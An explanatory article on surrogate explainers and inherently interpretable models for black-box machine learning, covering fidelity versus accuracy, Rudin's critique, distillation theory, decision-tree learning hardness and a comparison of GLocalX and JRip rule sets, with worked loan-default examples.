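# Surrogate explainers and inherently interpretable models as explanations of black boxes

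## What surrogate explainers and transparent models are

A surrogate explainer is a simple, readable model that imitates the predictions of a more complicated one. Data scientists build surrogates because many of the models that banks, hospitals and courts rely on are black boxes. Anyone with access can enter a case and see the prediction, but nobody can follow how the model reached it. A surrogate gives an approximate explanation. For example, a decision tree with five branches might imitate a neural network with many thousands of weights.

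An analyst can also train a simple, readable model directly on recorded outcomes, without using the black box's predictions. This directly trained model may still describe those predictions well, because two models that are both nearly always right must nearly always agree. Researchers disagree about whether a surrogate or a directly trained model describes a black box better, and much of the disagreement is about definitions.

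*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, is a black box only because it is secret. Its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. A surrogate can handle both kinds of black box the same way because it needs only the model's inputs and predictions.

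Transparency is a matter of degree and depends largely on a model's size. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) defines black-box and transparent models as functions with the same inputs and outputs but from different families, such as neural networks with one hidden layer for the black box and decision trees of depth three for the transparent model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes simplicity, meaning few features and few interactions between them, as the usual practical stand-in for transparency. The limit on depth matters because a tree with two thousand leaves would not be simple in this sense.

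### The main transparent forms

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions in which each path ends in a prediction. A rule set is a collection of if-then statements. In a rule list, these statements are ordered, and the first one that applies determines the prediction. Rudin gives an example with three rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

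A sparse linear model multiplies a few features by weights and adds the results. With whole-number weights, it becomes a points system like those doctors use. One such score for reoffending, also in Rudin's paper, has five items worth one point each. Four are added and one is subtracted, so the totals run from −1 (an 11.9% risk) to 4 (95.3%). Sparseness is essential to the model's interpretability. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, repeat a warning that a linear model with very many inputs is no more interpretable than a compact neural network.

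An additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve, so that the effect of income, say, can rise steeply at first and then flatten out:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$, and $g$ is a fixed transformation that lets the sum stand for a probability. A reader can plot each curve to see what that feature contributes. The GA2M variant adds terms $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ for pairs of features, which a reader can inspect as heat maps. Lenders are particularly interested in these models, and *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* lists GA2Ms and sparse decision trees among the readable options for credit decisions.

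### Two routes, six applicants

Suppose a lender once lent to six people and knows how each loan ended. It has since bought a black box that produces a default score between 0 and 1 and predicts default whenever the score is above 0.5. The lender runs the six old loan files through it.

| Applicant | Income (thousands) | Debt (thousands) | True outcome | Black box's score | Black box's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
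| A | 22 | 4 | repaid | 0.8 | default |
| B | 28 | 15 | defaulted | 0.9 | default |
| C | 35 | 12 | defaulted | 0.7 | default |
| D | 48 | 6 | repaid | 0.3 | repay |
| E | 60 | 8 | repaid | 0.2 | repay |
| F | 75 | 3 | repaid | 0.1 | repay |

To build a surrogate, the analyst fits a transparent model to the black box's column instead of the true outcomes. If that model is the smallest possible tree, with a single question, the best question is whether income is below 40, which reproduces all six of the black box's labels. To build a directly trained model, the analyst fits the same kind of tree to the true outcomes. The best question is then whether debt is above 10, which gets all six outcomes right.

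So the two routes give different explanations, one based on income and the other on debt. They disagree only on applicant A, the one applicant the black box gets wrong.

An analyst building a surrogate can invent new applicants and query the black box for their labels. This doesn't work when training a transparent model directly on true outcomes, because an invented applicant has none. TREPAN, an algorithm from the 1990s, uses such queries to help build its decision trees.

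Both trees above are global, meaning that they are meant to describe the black box for every possible applicant. A local surrogate describes it only near one case. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) calls LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) probably the most prominent method of this kind. To explain the prediction for applicant A, an analyst using LIME would generate artificial applicants, collect the black box's predictions for them, give more weight to those who resemble A, and fit a small linear model to the weighted data. It is easier for a simple model to match the black box over a small area. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) analyses this as a trade-off between coverage, simplicity and faithfulness, in which reducing coverage allows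 a better combination of the other two. However, an explanation fitted near A may be useless for F. LIME can also give different explanations of the same prediction, depending on how the analyst defines the neighbourhood.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely a model's predictions match those of the black box on unseen cases. Accuracy is how closely they match the true outcomes on unseen cases. Write $m(x_i)$ for the transparent model's prediction in case $i$, $b(x_i)$ for the black box's and $y_i$ for the truth. When the predictions are labels, both measures are shares of agreement:

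$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[m(x_i) = b(x_i)] \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[m(x_i) = y_i]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. When the predictions are numbers, the usual measure is R squared:

$$R^2_{\text{fidelity}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (m(x_i) - b(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (b(x_i) - \bar b)^2}$$

where $\bar b$ is the black box's average prediction. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the model does no better than repeating that average for everyone. Putting $y$ in place of $b$ gives the version for accuracy. Other choices exist. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) uses the share of matches for labels but an average relative error for numbers.

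In the loan example, each branch of a tree predicts the average of its training targets. The surrogate, which is fitted to the scores, predicts 0.8 below the income threshold and 0.2 above it. The directly trained model, with default coded as 1, predicts 1 for high debt and 0 for low debt.

| | Surrogate (income) | Directly trained model (debt) |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, share of labels | 6/6 = 100% | 5/6 = 83% |
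| Fidelity, R squared | 0.93 | −0.52 |
| Accuracy, share of labels | 5/6 = 83% | 6/6 = 100% |
| Accuracy, R squared | 0.37 | 1.00 |

These figures come from the same six people the trees were trained on. A real study needs to test the trees on new applicants, because a large enough tree can memorise its training cases.

The directly trained model in the second column matches the black box's labels fairly well, getting one person in six wrong. But it predicts the black box's scores less accurately than guessing 0.5 for everyone would. Its squared errors add up to 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the constant guess. Most of that error comes from applicant A, for whom the model predicts 0 and the black box gives 0.8. Two studies of this same pair of models could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the debt rule if they used different measures.

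### Agreement by chance

Agreement rates can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a black box approves 95 of 100 applicants. A surrogate that approves everybody agrees with it 95% of the time but explains nothing. A surrogate that rejects six people, including three of the five the black box rejects, also agrees 95% of the time, but it has captured part of how the black box distinguishes between applicants.

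Cohen's kappa separates the two. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two unrelated sets of predictions would reach if each kept its own rate of approvals and rejections:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

For the constant guess, $p_e$ is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so kappa is 0. For the surrogate, $p_e$ is 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.896, so kappa is about 0.52. In the six-person example, the directly trained model's 83% agreement with the black box gives a kappa of 0.67, and the surrogate's kappa is 1.

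The correction also matters on real data. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automatic classifiers that judged whether language models had given their reasoning faithfully. The classifiers agreed on 70.7% of cases of one type and 82.3% of another, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was almost the same for both (0.36 and 0.35).

Some researchers instead compute fidelity separately for each class. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of explanation metrics, lists this approach for imbalanced data. The constant guess would score 95 out of 95 on approvals and 0 out of 5 on rejections. These scores are arguably easier to read than kappa, and people usually ask about the rejections.

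### Explaining a black box and replacing it

Fidelity and accuracy conflict wherever the black box is wrong. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, made this point about rules extracted from neural networks. When an analyst adjusts the rules for a case that the network gets wrong, copying the network's answer lowers the rules' accuracy, and giving the right answer lowers their fidelity. The black box gets Applicant A wrong and the surrogate copies the error, so the two have the same accuracy, five out of six.

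The standard checklist at the time, from 1995, included both accuracy and fidelity, along with consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou thought this confused two goals. Someone who wants an accurate, readable model to use instead of the network should drop fidelity, since the network is only a tool for building that model. If the goal is to understand how the network behaves, accuracy should be dropped instead, because rules that predict better than the network hide its mistakes.

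Bewley (2020) thinks many researchers still confuse the two, and *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* gives an example from simulated driving. Decision trees learned to copy the actions of black-box driving policies. The largest trees matched the policies on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes, so near-perfect fidelity on individual actions did not show which tree drove best.

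The same gap appears in ordinary prediction. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks and found several that matched the network closely yet predicted the true outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Those surrogates would be the wrong choice for replacing the network, but their poor accuracy doesn't matter to someone trying to understand it.

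### Rudin's argument and the reply to it

In a 2019 journal article, Rudin argues that people should use transparent models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes.

Part of the case is the logical argument that an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model, and nobody would then need the original. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that users can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. This conclusion seems a little hasty, because anyone who can query the black box can check whether the surrogate gives the same answer for a particular applicant.

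That check cannot show whether the two models reach the answer in the same way, and Rudin's objection is harder to meet on this point. A surrogate can reproduce predictions using features that the black box does not use. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history correlate with race, so the linear model could pick up a racial pattern even if COMPAS does not use race beyond those correlations. The loan example has the same problem, because a black box that relied on postcodes could have produced the same six labels that income reproduces.

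Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three-rule list above performs about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. To explain this, Rudin theorizes that limited data usually allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy (the Rashomon effect), and that a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. She adds that she has yet to find a high-stakes application that needs a full black box. Her long experience is some evidence that such applications can do without one, but it covers only a few fields and cannot settle the question for all of them.

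This leads to a proposed rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate transparent model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the rule as requiring the deployer to prove that no such model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well transparent methods perform on the same task.

The basic reply is that black boxes are already in use, and the people they affect want to know about the decisions they got. As Burkart and Huber remark, people rarely ask for reasons when a loan is approved, but they want them when it is rejected. *Towards algorithm auditing* reports that under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, credit-scoring firms supply a list of reasons, generally no more than four. Suppose applicant A applies for a second loan and the black box rejects her, although the debt rule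 predicts that she will repay. This is a good argument for replacing the black box, but it doesn't help explain why the black box rejected her.

Some users may also have good reasons to keep a black box. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that transparent models don't suit many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Anyone who uses a black box for this reason then needs a tool for interpreting its predictions. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) also defends such explanations against critics who dismiss them as "fool's gold".

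Even if the reply is right, the explanation need not come from a surrogate. A directly trained model that matched the black box equally well would also serve, at least as a description of the black box's predictions. Mahya and Fürnkranz (2023) compared the two approaches in *An Empirical Comparison of Interpretable Models to Post-Hoc Explanations* and reported that directly trained models often match a black box at least as closely as surrogates do.

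## Theory: what changes when a model is fitted to a black box instead of the data

Part of what Mahya and Fürnkranz reported probably follows from the models' accuracy alone, since accurate models must often agree. A surrogate can agree with the black box more often than accuracy guarantees, but how much more depends on the kind of mistakes the black box makes, and for some black boxes the gain is zero.

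### How accuracy limits fidelity

Take two yes-or-no classifiers with accuracies $a$ and $b$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If both are right in a share $r$ of cases, both are wrong in a share $1 - a - b + r$, so they agree in a share $1 - a - b + 2r$. The share $r$ cannot exceed the smaller of the two accuracies, and it cannot fall below $a + b - 1$. For classifiers that are right at least half the time, this gives

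$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; \text{fidelity} \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

*Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares the errors of neural networks with those of people, derives the same limits. If the two classifiers err independently, fidelity equals $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$.

Suppose a black box is right 90% of the time and a directly trained rule list 85% of the time. They must agree on between 75% and 95% of cases, and they would agree on 78% if their errors were independent. Real models probably agree more often than that, because some cases are hard for any model. In the loan example, the debt rule was right about all six applicants and the black box about five, so both limits equal 5/6 and the rule's fidelity had to be 83%.

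Guaranteed agreement explains little, as with the surrogate that approved everybody. One remedy, the error consistency measure, subtracts the agreement that independent errors would produce. It uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa, but computes chance agreement from the two accuracies instead of from the rates of each answer. For the pair above, an observed agreement of 88% gives (0.88 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.45. The highest possible value for this pair is 0.77, because their agreement cannot exceed 95%. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) warns that two classifiers with very different accuracies can never score high on this measure, so a low score may mean only that the transparent model is less accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a version that uses predicted probabilities and also covers tasks with more than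 two possible answers. In such tasks, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, so the independence formula above overstates chance agreement.

### The projection identity

These limits apply to any two models, however an analyst built them. Comparing the two routes is easier with numerical predictions and squared error.

From here on, let $m(x)$ be the true average outcome for cases with features $x$ (in the previous section, $m$ stood for the transparent model), and let $f(x)$ be the black box's prediction. Let $\|h\|^2$ be the average of $h(x)^2$ over all cases. Suppose the transparent models form a linear subspace, which means that adding two of them, or multiplying one by a number, gives another transparent model. Linear models on a fixed list of features have this property, as do additive models with unrestricted curves, for which Selbæk and Hammer prove a projection theorem.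 For any target $h$, let $Ph$ be the transparent model closest to it.

With unlimited data, an analyst who fits a transparent model to the true outcomes gets $Pm$, because the noise in individual outcomes averages out. An analyst who fits one to the black box gets $Pf$. The gap between the black box and the directly trained model then splits into two pieces:

$$f - Pm = (f - Pf) + P(f - m)$$

The first piece is what no transparent model can capture of the black box, and it is at right angles to every model in the class. The second piece is itself a transparent model. Pythagoras' theorem therefore applies, and the same argument works with $f$ and $m$ exchanged:

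$$\|f - Pm\|^2 = \|f - Pf\|^2 + \|P(f-m)\|^2$$

$$\|m - Pf\|^2 = \|m - Pm\|^2 + \|P(f-m)\|^2$$

By the first line, the surrogate beats the directly trained model on fidelity by exactly $\|P(f-m)\|^2$. By the second, it loses exactly the same amount of accuracy. The difference $f - m$ is the black box's error, and $P(f-m)$ is the part of that error that a transparent model can represent. Nothing else separates the two routes. (Scoring against individual outcomes instead of $m$ adds the same noise to both models' errors and leaves the difference unchanged.)

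Suppose, for example, that $x$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the transparent models are straight lines. The truth is a line with a slight bend, $m = 2x + (x^2 - 2/3)$, and the black box has too steep a slope, $f = m + 0.5x$. The bend averages zero and is uncorrelated with $x$, so it does not affect the best line. The directly trained model is therefore $2x$, and the surrogate is $2.5x$.

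| $x$ | Truth $m$ | Black box $f$ | Directly trained line | Surrogate line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.67 | −2.17 | −2 | −2.5 |
| 0 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 2.83 | 2 | 2.5 |

The surrogate's mean squared error against the black box is 2/9, which is the size of the bend, and the directly trained line's is 7/18. Against the truth, the surrogate's error is 7/18 and the directly trained line's is 2/9. In both cases, the errors differ by 1/6, the mean square of $0.5x$.

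Now suppose the black box gets the slope right but exaggerates the bend, so that its error is $0.5(x^2 - 2/3)$. No straight line can represent any of this error, so fitting to the black box and fitting to the data both give $2x$. The error of this line is 1/2 against the black box and 2/9 against the truth. Fitting to the black box gains nothing, even though the black box is wrong and the line describes it rather badly.

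A surrogate has the greatest advantage over a directly trained model when the black box makes simple, systematic mistakes, such as being too harsh on everyone with a low income. The directly trained model misses such mistakes entirely. The surrogate's advantage can never exceed the black box's mean squared error, though, so it is small when the black box is very accurate. Neither model shows mistakes that the transparent class cannot represent, and someone could exploit this weakness. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) proves, for a simple setting with decision trees, that an operator who has to supply a surrogate can discriminate against certain clients without the surrogate revealing it.

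The representable error is exactly zero in one common situation. *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) proves that a regression model using only some of a larger regression model's features reaches the same solution whether it learns from the larger model's predictions or from the true outcomes, both with unlimited data and on a fixed dataset. In linear and logistic regression, the best weights depend on the targets only through one total per feature, the sum of feature times target. Fitting the larger model forces its predictions to reproduce those totals, so replacing the outcomes with its predictions leaves the smaller model's weights unchanged. The proof doesn't cover boosted trees, heavily regularised networks or a black box trained on another population, where a surrogate is more likely to differ from a model fitted to the data.

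### Small samples and noisy outcomes

Noise in the outcomes does no harm with unlimited data, but with little data it increases error, more for the directly trained model than for the surrogate. Suppose an analyst has $n$ cases, the transparent model has $d$ coefficients, the outcomes scatter around $m$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and somebody else built the black box from other data. Fitting to the outcomes then adds an average of $\sigma^2 d/n$ to the directly trained model's error, whichever target that error is measured against. The surrogate avoids this added error because the black box always gives the same prediction for the same case.

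In the example with the exaggerated slope, the line has two coefficients. If the noise variance is 1 and the analyst has two cases at each value of $x$, the penalty is 2/6, or a third.

| Mean squared error | Surrogate | Directly trained, unlimited data | Directly trained, six cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the black box | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Against the truth | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

With six cases, the surrogate is better on both measures. The two models are equally accurate at twelve cases, and beyond that the directly trained model is more accurate.

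This advantage disappears if the black box has not smoothed the noise away. If a black box reproduces its training outcomes perfectly, querying it on the same cases returns those outcomes, noise included. A surrogate fitted to them is then identical to the directly trained model.

The same reasoning appears in the literature on distillation, where a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher". Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, began with an ideal teacher that supplies the true probability of each outcome. An applicant with a 30% risk of default enters the records as either a default or a repayment, whereas the ideal teacher always reports 0.3. The student's measured loss $\ell$ normally varies for two reasons:

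$$\mathrm{Var}[\ell] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(\ell \mid x)\big]$$

The first term reflects which applicants happen to be in the sample, and the second reflects how each one's loan happened to turn out. Training on the true probabilities removes the second term, so the student minimises a less variable estimate of its real error. Menon and colleagues checked this with logistic regression on artificial data with ten features, repeating each comparison 100 times. Students trained on the true probabilities were noticeably more accurate when the sample was small, and the gap narrowed as the sample grew.

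Real teachers are imperfect, and for these Menon and colleagues bounded the gap between the student's measured loss and its true loss by a sum of two terms. The first is inversely proportional to the sample size. The second depends on how far the teacher's probabilities are from the true ones, and more data for the student does not reduce it. This second term corresponds to $\|P(f-m)\|^2$ in the identity, but it is cruder because it counts all of the teacher's error, not only the part the student can represent. The bound may therefore be loose, as Menon and colleagues acknowledge.

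The most accurate teacher is therefore not always the best. On a standard set of images in 100 categories, Menon and colleagues trained networks with 8 to 56 layers and used each to teach an 8-layer network. The teachers' accuracy kept rising with depth, but their probabilities were best at 14 layers, and the 14-layer teacher produced the most accurate student. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) accept this account in their review, *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) reports that teachers whose probabilities are closer to the true ones also make the student's training less erratic.

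Fang and colleagues treat a teacher's predictions as prior information and combine them with the real outcomes. In effect, each case receives some imaginary outcomes in the proportions the teacher predicts. With a weight of ten, an applicant whose predicted risk is 30% would count as three imaginary defaults and seven repayments, plus the one real outcome. This is a sensible way to use a good black box when records are scarce, if the aim is an accurate transparent model.

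Xie and colleagues instead attribute the benefit to faster training, and conclude that distillation doesn't lead to a better final model. In their analysis, distillation removes the noise in the outcomes from each training step, so the student approaches the same solution more steadily. The two positions are compatible because they assume teachers with different sources of information. Xie and colleagues analyse a teacher that has seen only the student's own fixed dataset, while the ideal teacher of Menon and colleagues supplies probabilities that no small sample could reveal. A lender who buys a score built from millions of other people's loans is closer to the case Menon and colleagues describe. If the lender fits a large regression to its own files and then distils it into a smaller one, Xie and colleagues' theorem applies and the surrogate will contain no new information.

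### Where the queries fall

An analyst can query a black box on as many invented cases as the budget allows, which drives the surrogate's sampling error towards zero. But as Poyiadzi and colleagues note, the inputs used to fit a surrogate need not be the original data, and the projection $P$ depends on them, so the line closest to the black box over one population may not be the closest over another.

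In the running example, suppose the analyst queries the black box with the exaggerated slope only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. The surrogate passes exactly through both points, with a slope of 3.5, but misses the black box by 2 at $x = -1$. Its mean squared error over the whole population is 4/3, more than three times the 7/18 of the directly trained line, so it is the worse explanation despite agreeing perfectly on the queried cases. Choosing the right cases can help just as much. In oracle coaching, the analyst has the black box label the cases that the transparent model will later predict.

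In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) showed that distillation needs on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ cases, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated rate of disagreement and $\delta$ the tolerated chance of failure. This holds if the simple class can match every model of the original kind arbitrarily closely. With both tolerances at 5%, the number is about 60, times a constant, however large the classes are. Learning from outcomes has no such guarantee. But a readable model can rarely match a black box perfectly, and finding the best available approximation can take many more cases. For some classes, no finite number is enough. Boix-Adserà also assumes full access to the original model, including a network's weights, which an outside auditor would not have.

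Unlimited queries don't guarantee accuracy either. In *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) studied students trained only on a teacher's predictions for new inputs, where teacher and student are models of the same type. Such a student can outperform its teacher or do substantially worse. Blending the two models' predictions with the right weights almost always improves on the teacher, but finding those weights requires at least a small set of true outcomes.

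### Scores and labels

The identity assumes that the black box returns scores, but many return only labels, which gives the surrogate a different target. Suppose one group of borrowers defaults 10% of the time and another 40% of the time. A perfect black box predicts repayment for both groups, because most borrowers in each group repay. A surrogate fitted to its labels predicts repayment for everyone, with 100% fidelity, and loses the difference between the groups. A surrogate fitted to the scores would keep the difference, as would a model trained directly on the outcomes.

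The black box's labels also have the advantage of removing noise. In a group of borrowers with a 70% default rate, a perfect black box labels everyone a default, although three in ten repaid. If a branch of a directly trained tree ends in five such borrowers, there is a 16% chance that most of them repaid and the branch wrongly predicts repayment. A surrogate's branch avoids this error because all five borrowers have the same label.

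### Trees

Decision trees of limited size do not form a linear subspace, since the sum of two small trees is usually a bigger tree. The exact exchange of fidelity for accuracy therefore does not hold for them. With unlimited data, the small tree that best fits the black box must still match the black box at least as well as the small tree that best fits the truth does. But standard software builds trees greedily instead of searching for the best one. It chooses the most useful first question, then the most useful second question, without revising earlier choices.

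Greedy learning can reverse the expected result. In one example, there are three yes-or-no features, and all eight combinations are equally common. The true outcome is 1 if exactly one of the first two features is present and 0 otherwise, plus 0.1 if the first is present. The black box computes the same thing, except that it adds the 0.1 if the third feature is present, not the first. Each tree has a maximum depth of two.

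A greedy surrogate splits first on the third feature, the only one that is useful by itself, which leaves one split for a pattern that needs two. Its mean squared error against the black box is 0.25. A greedy tree trained on the truth splits on the first feature, then the second, and captures the main pattern. Its error against the black box is only 0.005, although the analyst who built it never used the black box. The best possible surrogate would have an error of 0.0025. The case is contrived, but Vidal and Ferry cite several studies in which optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new cases than greedy ones. Differences of that size could easily hide a real difference between fitting to the black box and fitting to the data, or create a false one.

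Finding the best tree is hard in principle. Suppose a small tree reproduces a black box exactly, and an analyst who can query the black box freely wants a tree of the same size that makes few errors. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, proved that this task is NP-hard, which means that no fast method can succeed in every case unless a very widely held conjecture is false. The proof turns a network of points and links into a function whose smallest tree grows with the smallest set of points touching every link. A fast way to extract the tree would also solve the problem of finding that set, which is known to be hard. The task remains hard even if the analyst has a complete description of the black box, and even if that description is already a tree that is larger than necessary. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability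 of decision tree learning*, showed that the problem is still hard if the analyst accepts a tree twice the minimum size, or any other fixed multiple of it.

Queries do help in one special case, when all combinations of yes-or-no features are equally common. A query method can then find a suitable tree in almost polynomial time, and *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) restates a version for black boxes that no small tree matches exactly. No comparably fast method is known for analysts who have only random examples. Among real applicants, some combinations are far more common than others, so it is unclear how much of this advantage remains in practice. The hardness results are also about worst cases, and Vidal and Ferry point out that modern solvers often find provably optimal solutions to problems that are NP-hard in general.

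### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

Zhou's dilemma concerned a single case that the network gets wrong, where the extracted rules can match either the network or the truth. For squared error and a linear class, the identity shows that choosing the model with the best fidelity raises its error against the truth by $\|P(f-m)\|^2$ above the minimum, and choosing the most accurate model raises its error against the network by the same amount. If the transparent class cannot represent any part of the black box's mistakes, this quantity is zero and the same model is best on both measures.

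For classifiers, high fidelity similarly limits how much more accurate a surrogate can be than the original model. Zhou noted that many researchers had extracted rules that predicted better than the original network, and that making these rules perfectly faithful would lower their accuracy to the network's. Rules with 98% fidelity to a network with 90% accuracy must be between 88% and 92% accurate.

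Zhou suspected that the dilemma depends partly on the amount of training data, but left the question for later work. The six-case example supports this suspicion, because with so few cases the surrogate was better on both measures and the analyst did not have to choose between them.

Bewley restated the dilemma for any measure of error and agreed with Zhou that an analyst should choose one goal, because no halfway point is coherent. Numerically, a compromise adds little error. Distillation often uses a weighted mixture of the teacher's predictions and the true outcomes as the target. With unlimited data and equal weights, the fitted line in the running example is $2.25x$, and its mean squared error is 0.26 against both the black box and the truth. Fitting to only one of them would give an error of 0.22 against that one and 0.39 against the other. Bewley's objection still matters when the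 model is used as an explanation. The slope is 2.5 for the black box and 2 for the true outcome, so a reader who takes 2.25 as the slope of either one is mistaken.

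## Experiments that compare fidelity directly

Mahya and Fürnkranz found that directly trained rules agreed with the black box more often than a surrogate's rules did on all four datasets where they compared rule sets. They had expected the surrogate to match the black box at least as closely as a directly trained model of the same kind, since only the surrogate has access to the black box. In theory, it should, as long as the analyst has enough data and a good fitting method.

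This doesn't contradict the theory, because the two rule sets came from different algorithms and different amounts of data. It is unclear how much of the result is due to those differences.

### How GLocalX and JRip build rules

The black box in this experiment was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Mahya and Fürnkranz explained it with GLocalX, a method that assembles a global surrogate from explanations of single cases. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi et al., 2018) calls this approach "local-first".

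The explanations of single cases come from LORE (local rule-based explanations), a variant of LIME that produces rules, such as "income below 30, therefore default", instead of feature weights. LORE creates its artificial applicants with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects candidates. It also produces counterfactual rules, which describe small changes that would reverse the decision.

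GLocalX sorts these local rules by similarity and tries to merge the closest pair. If the two rules agree, it joins them into a broader one. For example, "income below 30" and "income between 25 and 40", both predicting default, might become "income below 40". The broader rule covers more applicants but matches the black box less exactly. If the rules conflict, GLocalX narrows them, which preserves fidelity but makes them less general. It keeps a merged rule only if the result is simple and accurate enough, then moves on to the next pair. Finally, it discards rules with low fidelity, with a strictness set by the parameter α.

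JRip, the directly trained alternative, is a version of RIPPER, a rule learner from 1995. It learns one rule at a time from the true outcomes. For each rule, it uses two-thirds of the available cases to add conditions and the remaining third to remove conditions that don't help. Once the rules cover enough cases, JRip relearns individual rules in the context of the others. It gives a default prediction to anyone not covered by a rule.

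### The results for rules

Mahya and Fürnkranz reported the best α for each dataset.

| Dataset | GLocalX fidelity | JRip fidelity | GLocalX accuracy | JRip accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income above $50,000) | 0.942 | 0.957 | 0.762 | 0.839 |
| German (credit risk) | 0.764 | 0.809 | 0.700 | 0.712 |
| NHANES I (mortality) | 0.819 | 0.838 | 0.788 | 0.823 |
| COMPAS (reoffending within two years) | 0.804 | 0.836 | 0.756 | 0.782 |

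JRip's fidelity is 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points higher than GLocalX's. On datasets other than Adult, neither method matches the forest very well. JRip disagrees with it on 16% to 19% of cases and GLocalX on 18% to 24%.

For Adult, they also compared rule sets of different sizes.

| Rule set | Number of rules | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLocalX, α = 2 | 2 | 0.911 | 0.729 |
| GLocalX, α = 5 | 6 | 0.925 | 0.752 |
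| GLocalX, α = 10 | 10 | 0.942 | 0.762 |
| GLocalX, α = 25 | 26 | 0.929 | 0.752 |
| GLocalX, α = 95 | 96 | 0.856 | 0.723 |
| JRip | 28 | 0.957 | 0.839 |

JRip's fidelity is 0.957 with 28 rules, and GLocalX's is 0.929 with 26. The number of rules is only a rough measure of size because GLocalX's rules are generally shorter. One GLocalX rule predicts a high income for people aged 41 to 49 who work at least 57 hours a week. One of JRip's rules has six conditions, covering marriage, minimum and maximum age, working hours, occupation and education. JRip can therefore fit the data more closely even with the same number of rules.

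In the GLocalX rows, fidelity also drops from 0.942 to 0.856 as the rule set grows from 10 rules to 96. A larger surrogate can usually match a black box's predictions more closely, so the way GLocalX merges and filters rules, not the number of rules, probably limits its fidelity.

### Problems with the comparison

JRip was trained on 80% of each dataset and GLocalX on 20%, which for the German data means 800 applicants against 200. The black box's noise-free labels and the synthetic neighbours LORE generates partly compensate for GLocalX's smaller training set, but the fourfold difference still makes the comparison hard to interpret.

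The overlap in training data could also help JRip. Mahya and Fürnkranz trained the forest on 60% of the cases and JRip on 80%, including all of the forest's. An accidental pattern in the shared cases could therefore have led both models to make the same errors, which would increase their agreement. Mahya and Fürnkranz acknowledge that shared training data may produce such correlations. An outside auditor usually doesn't have the black box's training data, and a model trained on other records might agree with the black box less.

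One feature of the design favours GLocalX. Choosing the best α after seeing the results gives it several attempts, while JRip gets one.

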